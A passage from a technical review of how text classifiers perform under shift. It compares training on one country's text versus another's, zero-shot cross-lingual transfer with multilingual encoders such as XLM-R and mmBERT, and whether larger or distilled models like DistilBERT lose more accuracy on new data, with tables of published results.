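The test also can't show whether a model does worse on a country's text because that text differs from the training data or because it is harder to classify. *The ParlaSent-BCS dataset* (Mochtak, Rupnik and Ljubešić, 2022) shows how misleading this can be. Separate models were trained on sentences from the Croatian and Serbian parliaments, whose languages are very similar, and each was tested on both. The table gives macro-F1 for BERTić, a model pretrained on text from the region.

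| Trained on | Tested on Croatian | Tested on Serbian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian | 81.5 | 72.5 |
| Serbian | 79.5 | 71.3 |

In the first row, the model trained on Croatian sentences scores 9 points lower on Serbian ones. The model trained on Serbian sentences did no better on them, so the target drop is about −1 and the change of country does not explain the difference. The Serbian sentences were harder for the models, for reasons Mochtak and colleagues could not explain. They were not harder for people, since annotators agreed more often on them than on the Croatian sentences.

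This comparison is limited because the Croatian training set was about 30% larger and the whole test set had only 300 sentences. Croatian speakers also labelled everything, which removed any effect of using different coders in each country. Moving to a new country could still cause a real drop in performance on the manifestos, even though it caused almost none on these debates.

Adding text from neighbouring countries can even improve a classifier. In *Additive manifesto decomposition*, Ceron, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) fine-tuned XLM-R to sort sentences from German manifestos of 2021 into 14 categories. Accuracy was 62.5% after training on earlier German manifestos alone and 64.5% with Austrian and Swiss ones added. The larger training set also included manifestos from 2019, two years newer than the latest German ones in it, so more recent text may account for some of the gain.

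A better test of country transfer would keep the amount of training data fixed and vary only where it comes from. For Australian manifestos, it could work like this:

1. Set aside some whole Australian manifestos for testing.
2. Train one model on, say, 10,000 sentences from other countries.
3. Train another on 10,000 sentences from the remaining Australian manifestos, with the same range of years and mix of topics.
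4. Test both on the Australian manifestos set aside, and test the second model's counterpart for each other country on that country's own manifestos.
5. Ask coders from Australia and from another country to label the same sample of the test sentences.

The gap between the two models' scores on Australian text would measure the loss from training on foreign data. Comparing the home-trained models' scores would show whether Australian text is unusually hard. The last step would show how much of the loss comes from coders' habits. If those habits matter, a model trained on foreign labels should agree better with the foreign coder. Australia has 18,480 labelled sentences, enough for such a test, but Canada has only 3,047 in English, so a test there would need a much smaller training set.

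## Does multilingual pretraining carry a classifier into a new language?

A classifier fine-tuned on English can label text in another language if its encoder learned both languages in pretraining. On a standard test, recent encoders are 5 to 25 points less accurate in widely written languages such as French and Hindi than in English. For languages with little or no text in pretraining, the loss is often about 30 points or more, and a classifier's accuracy in English is almost no help in predicting it.

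### How one model learns many languages

A multilingual encoder has one list of tokens and one set of parameters for all its languages. It learns to fill in blanked-out tokens, as BERT does. Its training data mixes texts in different languages, with no dictionaries or translations.

An English sentence and its Hindi translation tend to end up with similar vectors, although nothing in the pretraining task requires this. There are probably several reasons. Digits, names and words such as "hotel" occur in many languages and give the model some common reference points. Words with the same meaning also appear in similar contexts, so in both English and Hindi the word for "nurse" tends to appear near the words for "hospital" and "patient". And the same parameters process every language, so the model can use a pattern learned from one language in the others. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation,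 because Pires and colleagues found that multilingual BERT transfers even between languages written in different scripts.

*A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) used bilingual dictionaries to check directly whether English words and their translations in 14 other languages have similar vectors. For each English word, the test finds the word in the other language with the nearest vector and checks whether the dictionary lists it as a translation.

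Similar vectors are enough for a classifier, as a small example shows. Suppose the encoder summarises each sentence in two numbers, c₁ and c₂, and the added layer has learned from English manifestos to label a sentence "welfare" whenever 2c₁ − c₂ is positive.

| "We will hire more nurses" | c₁ | c₂ | 2c₁ − c₂ | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In English | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Welfare |
| In Hindi | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Welfare |
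| In a language rare in pretraining | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Something else |

The Hindi vector only has to fall on the same side of the boundary as the English one, even if the two vectors differ. Fine-tuning on English text alone also changes the encoder, so the classifier works in Hindi only if the changes that help with English also move the Hindi vectors in a useful direction.

### Three designs that are easy to confuse

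In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, all the labelled training text is in one language, usually English, and the test text is in another. The encoder has usually been pretrained on unlabelled text in the test language. "Zero-shot" can also mean prompting a chatbot without giving it any examples, and some papers use the term in both senses.

Joint training uses labelled text in every language of interest, as the manifesto model for 38 languages did.

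Translation makes a multilingual encoder unnecessary. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) describes how one can either translate the new text into English and apply the English classifier, a method called translate-test, or translate the labelled English examples and train a new classifier on them. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), a study of Luxembourgish news comments, explains that translate-test passes translation mistakes on to the classifier, and that its users assume the model's greater skill in the larger language will more than make up for them.

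The same multilingual encoder can score very differently depending on which languages it is fine-tuned and tested on. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026) trained classifiers to label each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. When they trained a classifier built on multilingual BERT on one language and tested it on another, its macro-F1 averaged 39.4 over 72 pairs of languages. When they trained it on nine languages together and tested it on the same nine, it scored 82.6.

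Comparing those two figures exaggerates the difference between the designs. The first gives every pair of languages equal weight, while the second pools all the test sentences, most of which come from languages with plenty of training data. The joint model also had far more labelled text. Even when tested on their own language, the single-language models averaged only 48.8.

### Multilingual BERT, XNLI and XLM-R

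Google released multilingual BERT in 2018, and XNLI, the main test of cross-lingual transfer, appeared the same year. XNLI extends MNLI, an English dataset for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing scores about 33%. XNLI keeps the English training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs and adds test pairs that professional translators put into 14 other languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Urdu.

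XNLI isolates the effect of language unusually well. Every language has the same sentence pairs, translated, with the same labels, so a fall in accuracy from one language to another can't come from a new topic, a new mix of categories or differences between coders. It can still come from the translation, since a translator may lose the distinction that made one sentence contradict the other.

XLM-R followed in 2019. While developing it, Conneau and colleagues measured how adding languages affects a model of fixed size. Accuracy rose at first, especially for languages with little text, which benefited from related ones. Beyond about 15 languages, accuracy fell for all of them, which the researchers called the "curse of multilinguality". Average XNLI accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. A fixed number of parameters has to store the vocabulary, grammar and facts of every language,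 so each added language leaves less room for the others. A larger model reduces this loss of accuracy.

*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) then combined XNLI with other tests into a benchmark of nine tasks and 40 languages. The tasks include classifying pairs of sentences, labelling the words in a sentence, answering questions about a passage and finding a sentence's translation in a large collection. Its successor, *XTREME-R* (2021), describes XTREME's rule as allowing pretraining on any data but fine-tuning only in English. Hu and colleagues found that models matched people on many tasks in English but did considerably worse in other languages, especially at grammatical labelling and finding translations. Scores also varied widely between languages.

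### How well do current encoders transfer?

XLM-R stayed the standard choice for about six years. *MMBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement pretrained on 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The paper compared it with the smallest model in *EuroBERT* (2025), a family of encoders for 15 languages. That model has 210 million parameters. The table gives XNLI accuracy and the drop from English for the ten XNLI languages in EuroBERT's pretraining.

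| Language | mmBERT base | Drop | EuroBERT 210M | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 85.9 | | 84.7 | |
| Spanish | 81.2 | 4.7 | 76.7 | 8.0 |
| French | 80.2 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 8.8 |
| German | 79.6 | 6.3 | 72.5 | 12.2 |
| Chinese | 77.7 | 8.2 | 72.7 | 12.0 |
| Russian | 77.0 | 8.9 | 72.6 | 12.1 |
| Vietnamese | 76.2 | 9.7 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Arabic | 74.5 | 11.4 | 66.8 | 17.9 |
| Turkish | 73.8 | 12.1 | 66.4 | 18.3 |
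| Hindi | 71.1 | 14.8 | 60.6 | 24.1 |

These results are almost certainly zero-shot. Marone and colleagues follow XTREME, which requires fine-tuning only on English, and XNLI's own training set exists only in English, but they don't state outright that they fine-tuned this way for XNLI. They describe their question-answering tests as zero-shot from English.

The two models are only 1.2 points apart in English but 10.5 points apart in Hindi, so their English scores are a poor guide to choosing between them for Hindi text. A smaller version of mmBERT shows a milder form of the same pattern. It scored 85.8 in English, level with the base version, but 67.9 in Hindi, about 3 points lower. This is consistent with the idea that languages share a model's limited capacity, and that performance in English is the last to decline when capacity is short.

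The scores are somewhat optimistic because Marone and colleagues tried 28 combinations of learning rate and training length for each model and reported the best result on each task. Someone with no labelled Hindi text couldn't tell which combination was best for Hindi.

Average accuracy across all of XNLI's languages has risen only modestly since XLM-R, from 74.6% for XLM-R base to 77.1% for mmBERT base. Accuracy on English MNLI rose by a similar amount, from 85.0% to 87.7%. mmBERT therefore seems to be better at inference generally, with little sign that it is better at applying what it learned in one language to another.

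mmBERT has clearly improved on languages with very little text. Its developers began with 60 languages, added 50 more later, and introduced the other 1,700 or so only in the last stage, which used about 3% of the training tokens. They sampled each language in proportion to p^τ, where p is its share of the available text, and lowered τ from 0.7 to 0.3 as training went on. With τ at 0.7, a language with 100 times as much text as another appears 25 times as often, and with τ at 0.3 only 4 times as often. The developers hoped that a model already trained on Icelandic would learn Faroese quickly, and it did, at least for answering questions after fine-tuning on English ones. Including Faroese in the last stage raised the Faroese F1 score by 15.4 points, and including Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, raised the Tigrinya score by 12.1.

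### Languages with little text in pretraining

The ten languages in the XNLI table all have a great deal of text on the web. Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking what Matters*, tested a wider range of languages. In a small comparison, they fine-tuned XLM-R and two much larger models, of the kind used in chatbots, on English inference examples, then tested all three on other languages.

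| Model | Parameters | English | Average of other languages | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-R | 270 million | 83.5 | 54.6 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 90.2 | 56.5 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 91.3 | 55.0 | 36.3 |

The averages mix languages with very different amounts of text. Nguyen and colleagues don't list the languages behind these figures, but their inference tests cover about 30 languages besides English. Half are African, and ten of those were absent from XLM-R's pretraining. This probably explains why XLM-R's drop here is so much larger than those in the earlier table.

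Accuracy in English was a poor guide to accuracy in other languages. Gemma beat XLM-R by 7.8 points in English but by only 0.4 points in the other languages. Llama was worse than Gemma in English but slightly better in the other languages. On two tasks that label individual words, the larger models did much worse than XLM-R in other languages. On part-of-speech tagging, XLM-R scored 62.0, Gemma 49.1 and Llama 38.8.

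Larger models can transfer well when their pretraining covers the target languages. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a newer model about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 82.3% on seven other XNLI languages after fine-tuning only on English. All seven are among XNLI's original 2018 languages, so this result doesn't conflict with the low averages for Llama and Gemma.

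English accuracy can also be a poor guide for choosing between versions of a single model. *Don't Use English Dev* examined the usual practice of keeping the version of multilingual BERT that does best on held-out English. English accuracy was often unrelated to accuracy in the target language, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions. This may be one reason why four papers' results for the same model on the same news-classification task differed by as much as 17 points.

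SIB-200, a topic-classification test covering about 200 languages, shows most clearly what happens when a language is missing from pretraining. *Cross-Prompt Encoder for Low-Performing Languages* (Mikaberidze, Saghinadze and colleagues, 2025) reports XLM-R large's results on the test, averaged within three groups of languages. The averages exclude the seven languages with the most resources, such as English.

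| Fine-tuned on | In XLM-R's pretraining | Not in its pretraining | Hardest languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 86.2 | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Arabic | 86.5 | 54.7 | 33.3 |
| Chinese | 86.5 | 54.3 | 33.3 |

Accuracy was 32 points lower on languages outside the pretraining text. The language of the labels made almost no difference. On the hardest languages, all of them missing from pretraining, XLM-R scored below 60% even after fine-tuning on labelled text in the same language. The encoder has learned too little about these languages for any labels to be of much use, so a lack of labels can't be the main problem.

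Even among languages that XLM-R learned in pretraining, some are harder for a classifier than others. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) describes classifiers that decide whether a Wikipedia sentence needs a citation. When trained and tested in the same language, XLM-R large scored 88.7% in English but averaged 67.6% in five languages with few resources, including Albanian and Armenian. If a classifier trained in English scored lower in Albanian, part of the drop would therefore come from Albanian being harder. XNLI can't be used to measure such differences in difficulty because it has no original training data in languages other than English.

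### Can more training bring the languages together?

If a classifier fails because a language's vectors are in the wrong place, one remedy is to move them. Nguyen and colleagues did this before fine-tuning, in a step called realignment. They took pairs of translated sentences and averaged each sentence's word vectors. For a sentence with vector h and its translation with vector t, training raises the value of

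exp(sim(h, t)/0.1) / Σ exp(sim(h, h′)/0.1),

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and the sum runs over all the other sentences in the batch, including the translation. Suppose the translation has a similarity of 0.9 and there are two unrelated sentences, each with 0.7. The value is then 0.79. If training pushes the unrelated sentences down to 0.5, it rises to 0.96.

Realignment helped most in the languages where transfer was weakest. For languages with few resources that were absent from pretraining, the best version of the method raised average scores by up to 10 points, while scores in better-resourced languages fell slightly. Most of the benefit was in tasks that label individual words. Averaged over all the languages, realigning XLM-R with 65 languages raised its score for finding names from 51.1 to 57.1, but its accuracy on natural language inference only from 58.6 to 59.4.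 The method needs translated sentences, which are scarce for the languages that would gain most.

Labels in more languages help too. Mikaberidze and colleagues froze XLM-R and trained only a small add-on, using SIB-200 labels. Accuracy on languages missing from pretraining rose from 53.7% with labels in 3 languages to 57.2% with 7 and 60.8% with 92. They used the same cap on training steps each time, so the gain probably came from the variety of languages.

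### What predicts whether transfer will work?

The amount of pretraining text in a language is the most reliable predictor of how well a classifier will work in it. The XNLI table covers nine languages besides English. mmBERT scored between 77.0 and 81.2 in the five that had about 80 billion tokens or more in its first pretraining stage, and between 71.1 and 76.2 in the four that had 25 billion or fewer. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) also found that accuracy in a language on word-meaning tasks correlated strongly with that language's share of the pretraining text.

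The evidence that transfer depends on how closely languages are related is weaker than the evidence that it depends on the amount of pretraining text. mmBERT did better on Spanish, French and German than on Russian and Chinese, which are less close to English but had more text in the model's first training stage. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) summarises earlier work in which transfer was often better between similar languages, particularly those with similar word order. But languages that resemble English also tend to have a lot of text. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* reports that grammatical similarity was closely correlated with the amount of pretraining text, and was the weaker and less consistent predictor. On SIB-200, training on Chinese or Arabic worked as well as training on English for a wide range of languages, which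 also suggests that relatedness matters less.

Cross-lingual transfer can be limited even when languages share a script. Luxembourgish uses the Latin alphabet, is close to German and has a good deal of text online, but *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) concludes that models relying on transfer alone still have substantial limitations in it. The paper recommends combining transfer with data collected in Luxembourgish.

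Yamauchi and Katsurai compared several predictors in their study of scientific abstracts. They used a database of sounds, grammar, geography and ancestry to measure how close two languages are. They also measured how similarly abstracts in the two languages are organised, such as how common each category is and which category tends to follow which. They then correlated both measures with the results for 72 language pairs and four models.

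Linguistic closeness correlated significantly with transfer for only one of the four models (0.28), and that correlation disappeared when ranks were used instead of scores. Similar organisation correlated modestly with transfer for all four (0.31 to 0.37). The strongest correlation (0.49 to 0.86) was with the model's performance on its own source language. Some collections made better training data than others. After this was controlled for, the most consistent predictor was a similar mix of categories, which remained significant for three of the four models.

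This last predictor is a form of label shift. The Russian abstracts contained no background sentences and the Chinese ones had 4 in 24,649, so a classifier trained on either would have had almost no chance to learn the category. Each language's abstracts also came from particular databases and fields, so the differences may reflect journals as much as languages. Yamauchi and Katsurai acknowledge that their tests overstate significance because they treat pairs that share a language as independent. Still, the finding is relevant to manifestos, where the mix of topics varies between countries. XNLI can't reveal this kind of loss because its mix of labels is the same in every language.

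Linguistic features can help predict how much a model's training in one language benefits another. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) found that such predictions still worked when they held out a whole script or language family, so the features did more than identify related languages. But for pairs where both languages were new, the correlation between predicted and actual transfer fell to about 0.41. That may be enough to shortlist source languages, but it is too low to replace a test on labelled text.

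### A small gap between English and Romanian

Some studies report much smaller gaps between languages. In *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Vasile, Apostol and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to identify the relation between two marked words in a sentence, such as cause and effect. XLM-R base had a macro-F1 of 85.3 in English and 82.2 in Romanian, a gap of 3.1 points. The gap for XLM-R large was 1.8 points.

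These models had labelled examples in both languages, so the gaps don't measure zero-shot transfer. Vasile and colleagues used an AI model to translate about 8,000 English training sentences into Romanian, then trained XLM-R on both sets together. They translated the test sentences in the same way. In a sample of 100 translated training sentences, 26 had a problem with a marked word, and in 14 of those the word was still in English. Text written by Romanians might be harder to classify.

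With Romanian labels available, a multilingual encoder had little advantage over one made for Romanian. A Romanian version of BERT, trained only on the Romanian sentences, scored 82.4, about the same as XLM-R base. This suggests that someone who can obtain or translate enough labelled text should also try an encoder made for the target language. It doesn't show that the other languages were wasting XLM-R's capacity, because most of its extra parameters store its larger vocabulary.

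## Do larger models lose less, and do distilled models lose more?

A larger model usually scores higher on new data than a smaller one of the same design, but its score often falls just as much from the source data to the new data. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones, usually score a few points lower than the originals on the source data. They lose little more than the originals on most ordinary new text, but can lose much more on test sets built to expose shortcuts.

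### BERT base and BERT large

In image recognition, larger models tend to have a smaller gap between source and target accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues used their benchmark to test whether this holds for text. They compared several sizes of BERT and of ALBERT, a variant whose layers all share the same parameters, and the larger versions did not have smaller gaps.

The table gives their scores on target data, with the drop from source data in brackets. A negative drop means the score rose. The scores for sentence similarity are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

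| Shift | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, critics to public | 87.5 (4.4) | 88.3 (5.3) | 92.8 (2.8) |
| Film reviews, public to critics | 87.6 (4.3) | 88.6 (4.3) | 91.0 (3.4) |
| Inference, telephone to letters | 82.3 (−0.9) | 85.1 (−1.0) | 90.0 (−0.4) |
| Inference, telephone to face-to-face | 80.8 (0.7) | 83.2 (0.8) | 89.4 (0.2) |
| Reading, CNN to Daily Mail | 46.7 (6.6) | 59.8 (7.4) | 72.2 (−0.7) |
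| Reading, Daily Mail to CNN | 51.8 (−3.6) | 65.5 (−4.3) | 73.0 (0.0) |
| Similarity, image to video captions | 89.5 (2.3) | 90.5 (2.3) | 94.3 (−0.1) |
| Similarity, video to image captions | 85.8 (6.6) | 86.8 (7.1) | 90.4 (4.6) |
| Similarity, headlines to other news | 69.9 (17.1) | 63.6 (24.7) | 75.5 (15.8) |
| Similarity, other news to headlines | 73.0 (5.8) | 71.7 (9.9) | 83.9 (2.9) |

BERT large had a higher target score than BERT base in eight of the ten rows, by as much as 14 points in reading. But its drop was at most a point smaller than BERT base's, and in the last two rows it was 8 and 4 points larger. Similarly, on restaurant reviews, BERT base lost an average of 0.8 points across the twelve pairings of cuisines, and BERT large lost 0.9.

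RoBERTa large has about as many parameters as BERT large, but its drop was smaller in eight of the ten rows. In the other two, BERT large's score had risen on the target data. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining text as a likely reason. RoBERTa's developers also improved the training procedure, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text. More pretraining text does not by itself ensure a smaller drop. The GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion, but the models built on GloVe usually lost far more.

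### Larger models and later text

Agarwal and Nenkova repeated their tests on dated text with models of different sizes, though they did not train BERT large on the two tasks that classify whole texts. In the table below, "old" again means trained on the earliest of six periods and "new" means trained on the fifth. A negative deterioration score means the models did worse as the test data got later, and a higher adaptation score means newer labels helped more.

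| Task | Model | Old, on period 2 | Old, on period 6 | New, on period 6 | Deterioration score | Adaptation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names in tweets | DistilBERT | 59.3 | 60.0 | 69.0 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| | BERT base | 64.1 | 65.6 | 72.1 | +0.9 | 2.2 |
| | BERT large | 64.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | +2.7 | 1.1 |
| Negative reviews | DistilBERT | 59.9 | 62.9 | 73.7 | +2.9 | 5.7 |
| | BERT base | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.2 | +2.4 | 4.7 |
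| Newspaper sections | DistilBERT | 81.7 | 72.9 | 85.2 | −4.9 | 9.8 |
| | BERT base | 82.7 | 74.3 | 86.2 | −4.6 | 9.4 |

Model size mattered most for finding names. BERT base and BERT large, both trained on tweets from 2014, scored within a point of each other on 2015 tweets but six points apart on 2019 tweets. Agarwal and Nenkova suggest that smaller models memorise less during pretraining and so depend more on the labelled examples. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia up to about 2018, so BERT large may have memorised names that became common only after 2014. None of the three deterioration scores for names differed significantly from zero, however, so the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

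For newspaper sections, DistilBERT deteriorated only slightly more than BERT base. For negative reviews, DistilBERT's score rose more over time than BERT base's, though it was always lower. On a fourth task, restoring capital letters, size made almost no difference. The RoBERTa versions followed the same pattern on all four tasks. Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that smaller models generally deteriorate more, but the reviews are an exception.

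New labels helped the smaller models most. On newspaper sections, DistilBERT with new labels scored 85.2 and BERT base with old ones scored 74.3, so new labels helped far more than a larger model did. On names, a larger model helped more, since BERT large with old labels scored 71.7 and DistilBERT with new ones scored 69.0.

In *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023) compared a wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned models on about 50,000 automatically labelled tweets from 2016 to tell positive tweets from negative ones, then tested them on hand-labelled tweets from three years. Babbage and curie are versions of GPT-3, which, like T5, generates text. The table gives macro-F1, and the last column averages the relative drops from 2016 to each later year.

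| Model | Parameters | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.7 | 6.7% |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 74.2 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 8.4% |
| T5 base | 222 million | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 7.1% |
| T5 large | 737 million | 74.7 | 68.2 | 72.5 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 5.1% |

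Medina-Alias and Şimşek write that every larger version beat its smaller one in all three years, but in their scores RoBERTa large did not beat the smaller RoBERTa in 2021. The relative drop was larger for RoBERTa large than for the smaller RoBERTa, but for T5 and GPT-3 the larger version had the smaller drop. Most of these differences are under two points, and six models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

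Size was also a poor guide to performance across model families, since T5 base beat a GPT-3 version six times its size on the tweets from 2021. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was prompted without fine-tuning. It had the largest relative drops, about 9%, and scored below every fine-tuned model on the 2021 tweets. Longer training may also hurt performance on later text, since T5 base learned the task in a few hundred steps and further training lowered its scores on later tweets.

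### Newer tests with larger models

The clearest evidence that larger models can lose less comes from predicting what people did in psychology experiments, a task that only resembles text classification. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, on this task and tested them on experiments like those in the training data and on new ones. The table shows the advantage of a model ten times as large in nats, a unit of log probability. An advantage of 0.1 nats means the larger model gave people's actual responses a probability about 10% higher on average.

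| Family | Stage | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | Before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 | After fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | Before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 | After fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning almost removed larger models' advantage on familiar experiments but left most of it on new ones. A researcher who tested only on familiar experiments would have concluded that a small model was good enough. Fine-tuning also had limited value on new experiments, where only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. All fourteen beat it on familiar experiments.

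Nobody has shown that classifiers of party manifestos follow this pattern. People respond differently to the same experiment, which limits how well any model can predict their responses. That may be why the fine-tuned models scored similarly on familiar experiments and their differences showed only on new ones.

Other recent tests support the claim about scores but don't measure drops. *DACTYL* (2025) trained classifiers, including a distilled RoBERTa, to detect AI-written text. Their average score on texts from other collections rose with their size, though they still did badly on some. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) found that, when prompted with two examples, larger models classified text in many languages better than smaller ones did. However, an advantage on one new collection may not carry over to another. Boglioni and colleagues compared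 sizes of OPT and OLMo2 and found that the larger models' results on different outside test sets agreed no more closely than the smaller models' results did.

### How a small model learns from a large one

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). These outputs contain more information than ordinary training text, because the student also learns from them which other words are plausible. Sanh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___". The original text has a single correct word, but BERT gives high probabilities to both "day" and "life" and small ones to words such as "story" and "future".

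Some of the probabilities are so small that they would barely affect training. Dividing the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities makes the smaller ones count for more:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score for word i. Suppose there were only four possible words.

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
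| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| day | 4 | 70% | 53% |
| life | 3 | 26% | 32% |
| story | 1 | 4% | 12% |
| banana | −2 | 0.2% | 3% |

If tᵢ and sᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the same temperature, training lowers

−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. DistilBERT's training had two further aims. One was to fill in blanked-out words correctly, as in BERT's own pretraining, and the other was to make the student's vectors point in the same directions as the teacher's. Sanh and colleagues also gave DistilBERT a head start by copying every second layer of BERT into it.

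They removed these components one at a time and measured the effect on GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks. The score fell by 3.7 points when training started from random parameters, by 3.0 without the teacher's probabilities, by 1.5 without the comparison of vectors, and by only 0.3 without the blanked-out words.

DistilBERT has half of BERT base's layers but only 40% fewer parameters, because it keeps the full set of token vectors. On one task it took 410 seconds of computing, compared with 668 for BERT. The often-quoted figure that DistilBERT retains 97% of BERT's performance comes from their average GLUE scores, which were 77.0 for DistilBERT and 79.5 for BERT.

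That average combines very different results across tasks. DistilBERT scored only 0.6 points below BERT on IMDb film reviews, which are not part of GLUE. On RTE, a small inference task in GLUE, it scored 59.9, compared with 69.3 for BERT. Guessing would score about 50, so DistilBERT kept only about half of BERT's advantage over guessing. Sanh and colleagues did not test either model on new kinds of text.

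People usually fine-tune DistilBERT like any other encoder, without using the teacher again. They can also fine-tune the teacher first and then train the student to imitate the teacher's probabilities for each category. Several attempts to make distilled models more reliable use this second method.

### DistilBERT on tests built to mislead

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared BERT base with smaller models on three tasks. Each task had an ordinary test set and at least one that was designed so that a known shortcut would fail. For natural language inference, they trained the models on MNLI and also tested them on HANS. In HANS, the two sentences share nearly all their words, but the second may not follow from the first. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer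 thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words predicts that the second sentence always follows, which is correct for half of the pairs.

The second task was fact-checking, using the FEVER data set and two outside test sets in which models can no longer guess the answer from the wording of a claim. The third was recognising duplicate questions, using QQP and outside pairs from PAWS that share most of their words. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The fact-checking column for new claims averages the two outside sets, and the PAWS column gives results on the larger of two sets. Every model except BERT has 66 million parameters, as many as a six-layer BERT.

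| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, new claims | QQP | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 61.7 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| MiniLM (also distilled) | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 57.1 | 89.9 | 46.8 |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 56.5 | 90.0 | 46.0 |
| Six layers, pretrained without a teacher | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 58.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 |

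DistilBERT was 1.9 points behind BERT on MNLI and 8.6 points behind on HANS. To summarise such differences, Du and colleagues calculate each model's relative drop and divide it by BERT's. They call the result relative bias. On HANS, the relative drops are

BERT: (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290

DistilBERT: (82.3 − 51.2) / 82.3 = 0.378,

so DistilBERT's relative bias is 0.378 / 0.290 = 1.30. Du and colleagues print 1.289, slightly less than their rounded scores imply. A value above 1 means that the smaller model lost a larger share of its accuracy than BERT did. DistilBERT's relative bias was 1.183 for fact-checking and 1.006 for duplicate questions, so on the third task it lost hardly any more than BERT.

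The HANS result is hard to interpret because DistilBERT's 51.2% is so close to the 50% expected from guessing. All four small models scored between 51.2% and 52.2%, too close together to rank. Relative bias can even make the better model look worse. It was 1.309 on HANS for MiniLM and 1.247 for BERT's first six layers, mainly because MiniLM had scored higher on MNLI and so its accuracy could drop by more. PAWS has a similar problem, because BERT itself was wrong on more than half of the pairs and its accuracy could not drop much further.

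Having fewer layers seems to explain most of the loss in the four small models that Du and colleagues tested. All four did worse than BERT on every outside test set, and their average relative biases were very close: 1.159 and 1.162 for the two distilled models, 1.155 for BERT's first six layers, and 1.130 for the model pretrained without a teacher. Du and colleagues conclude that distillation plays a significant part in the loss, because the distilled models had the highest averages. The model pretrained without a teacher beat the distilled ones by about 2 points on fact-checking, but each outside fact-checking set has only 712 examples.

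Pruning, another way to compress a model, also lowered accuracy on HANS. Du and colleagues removed the parameters closest to zero while fine-tuning BERT. With 20% of them gone, accuracy on MNLI was 84.4%, slightly higher than without pruning, but accuracy on HANS had fallen from 59.8% to 55.5%. With 60% gone, accuracy was still 83.4% on MNLI but only 52.8% on HANS. HANS scores vary a lot between random seeds, and each of these is an average of only three runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

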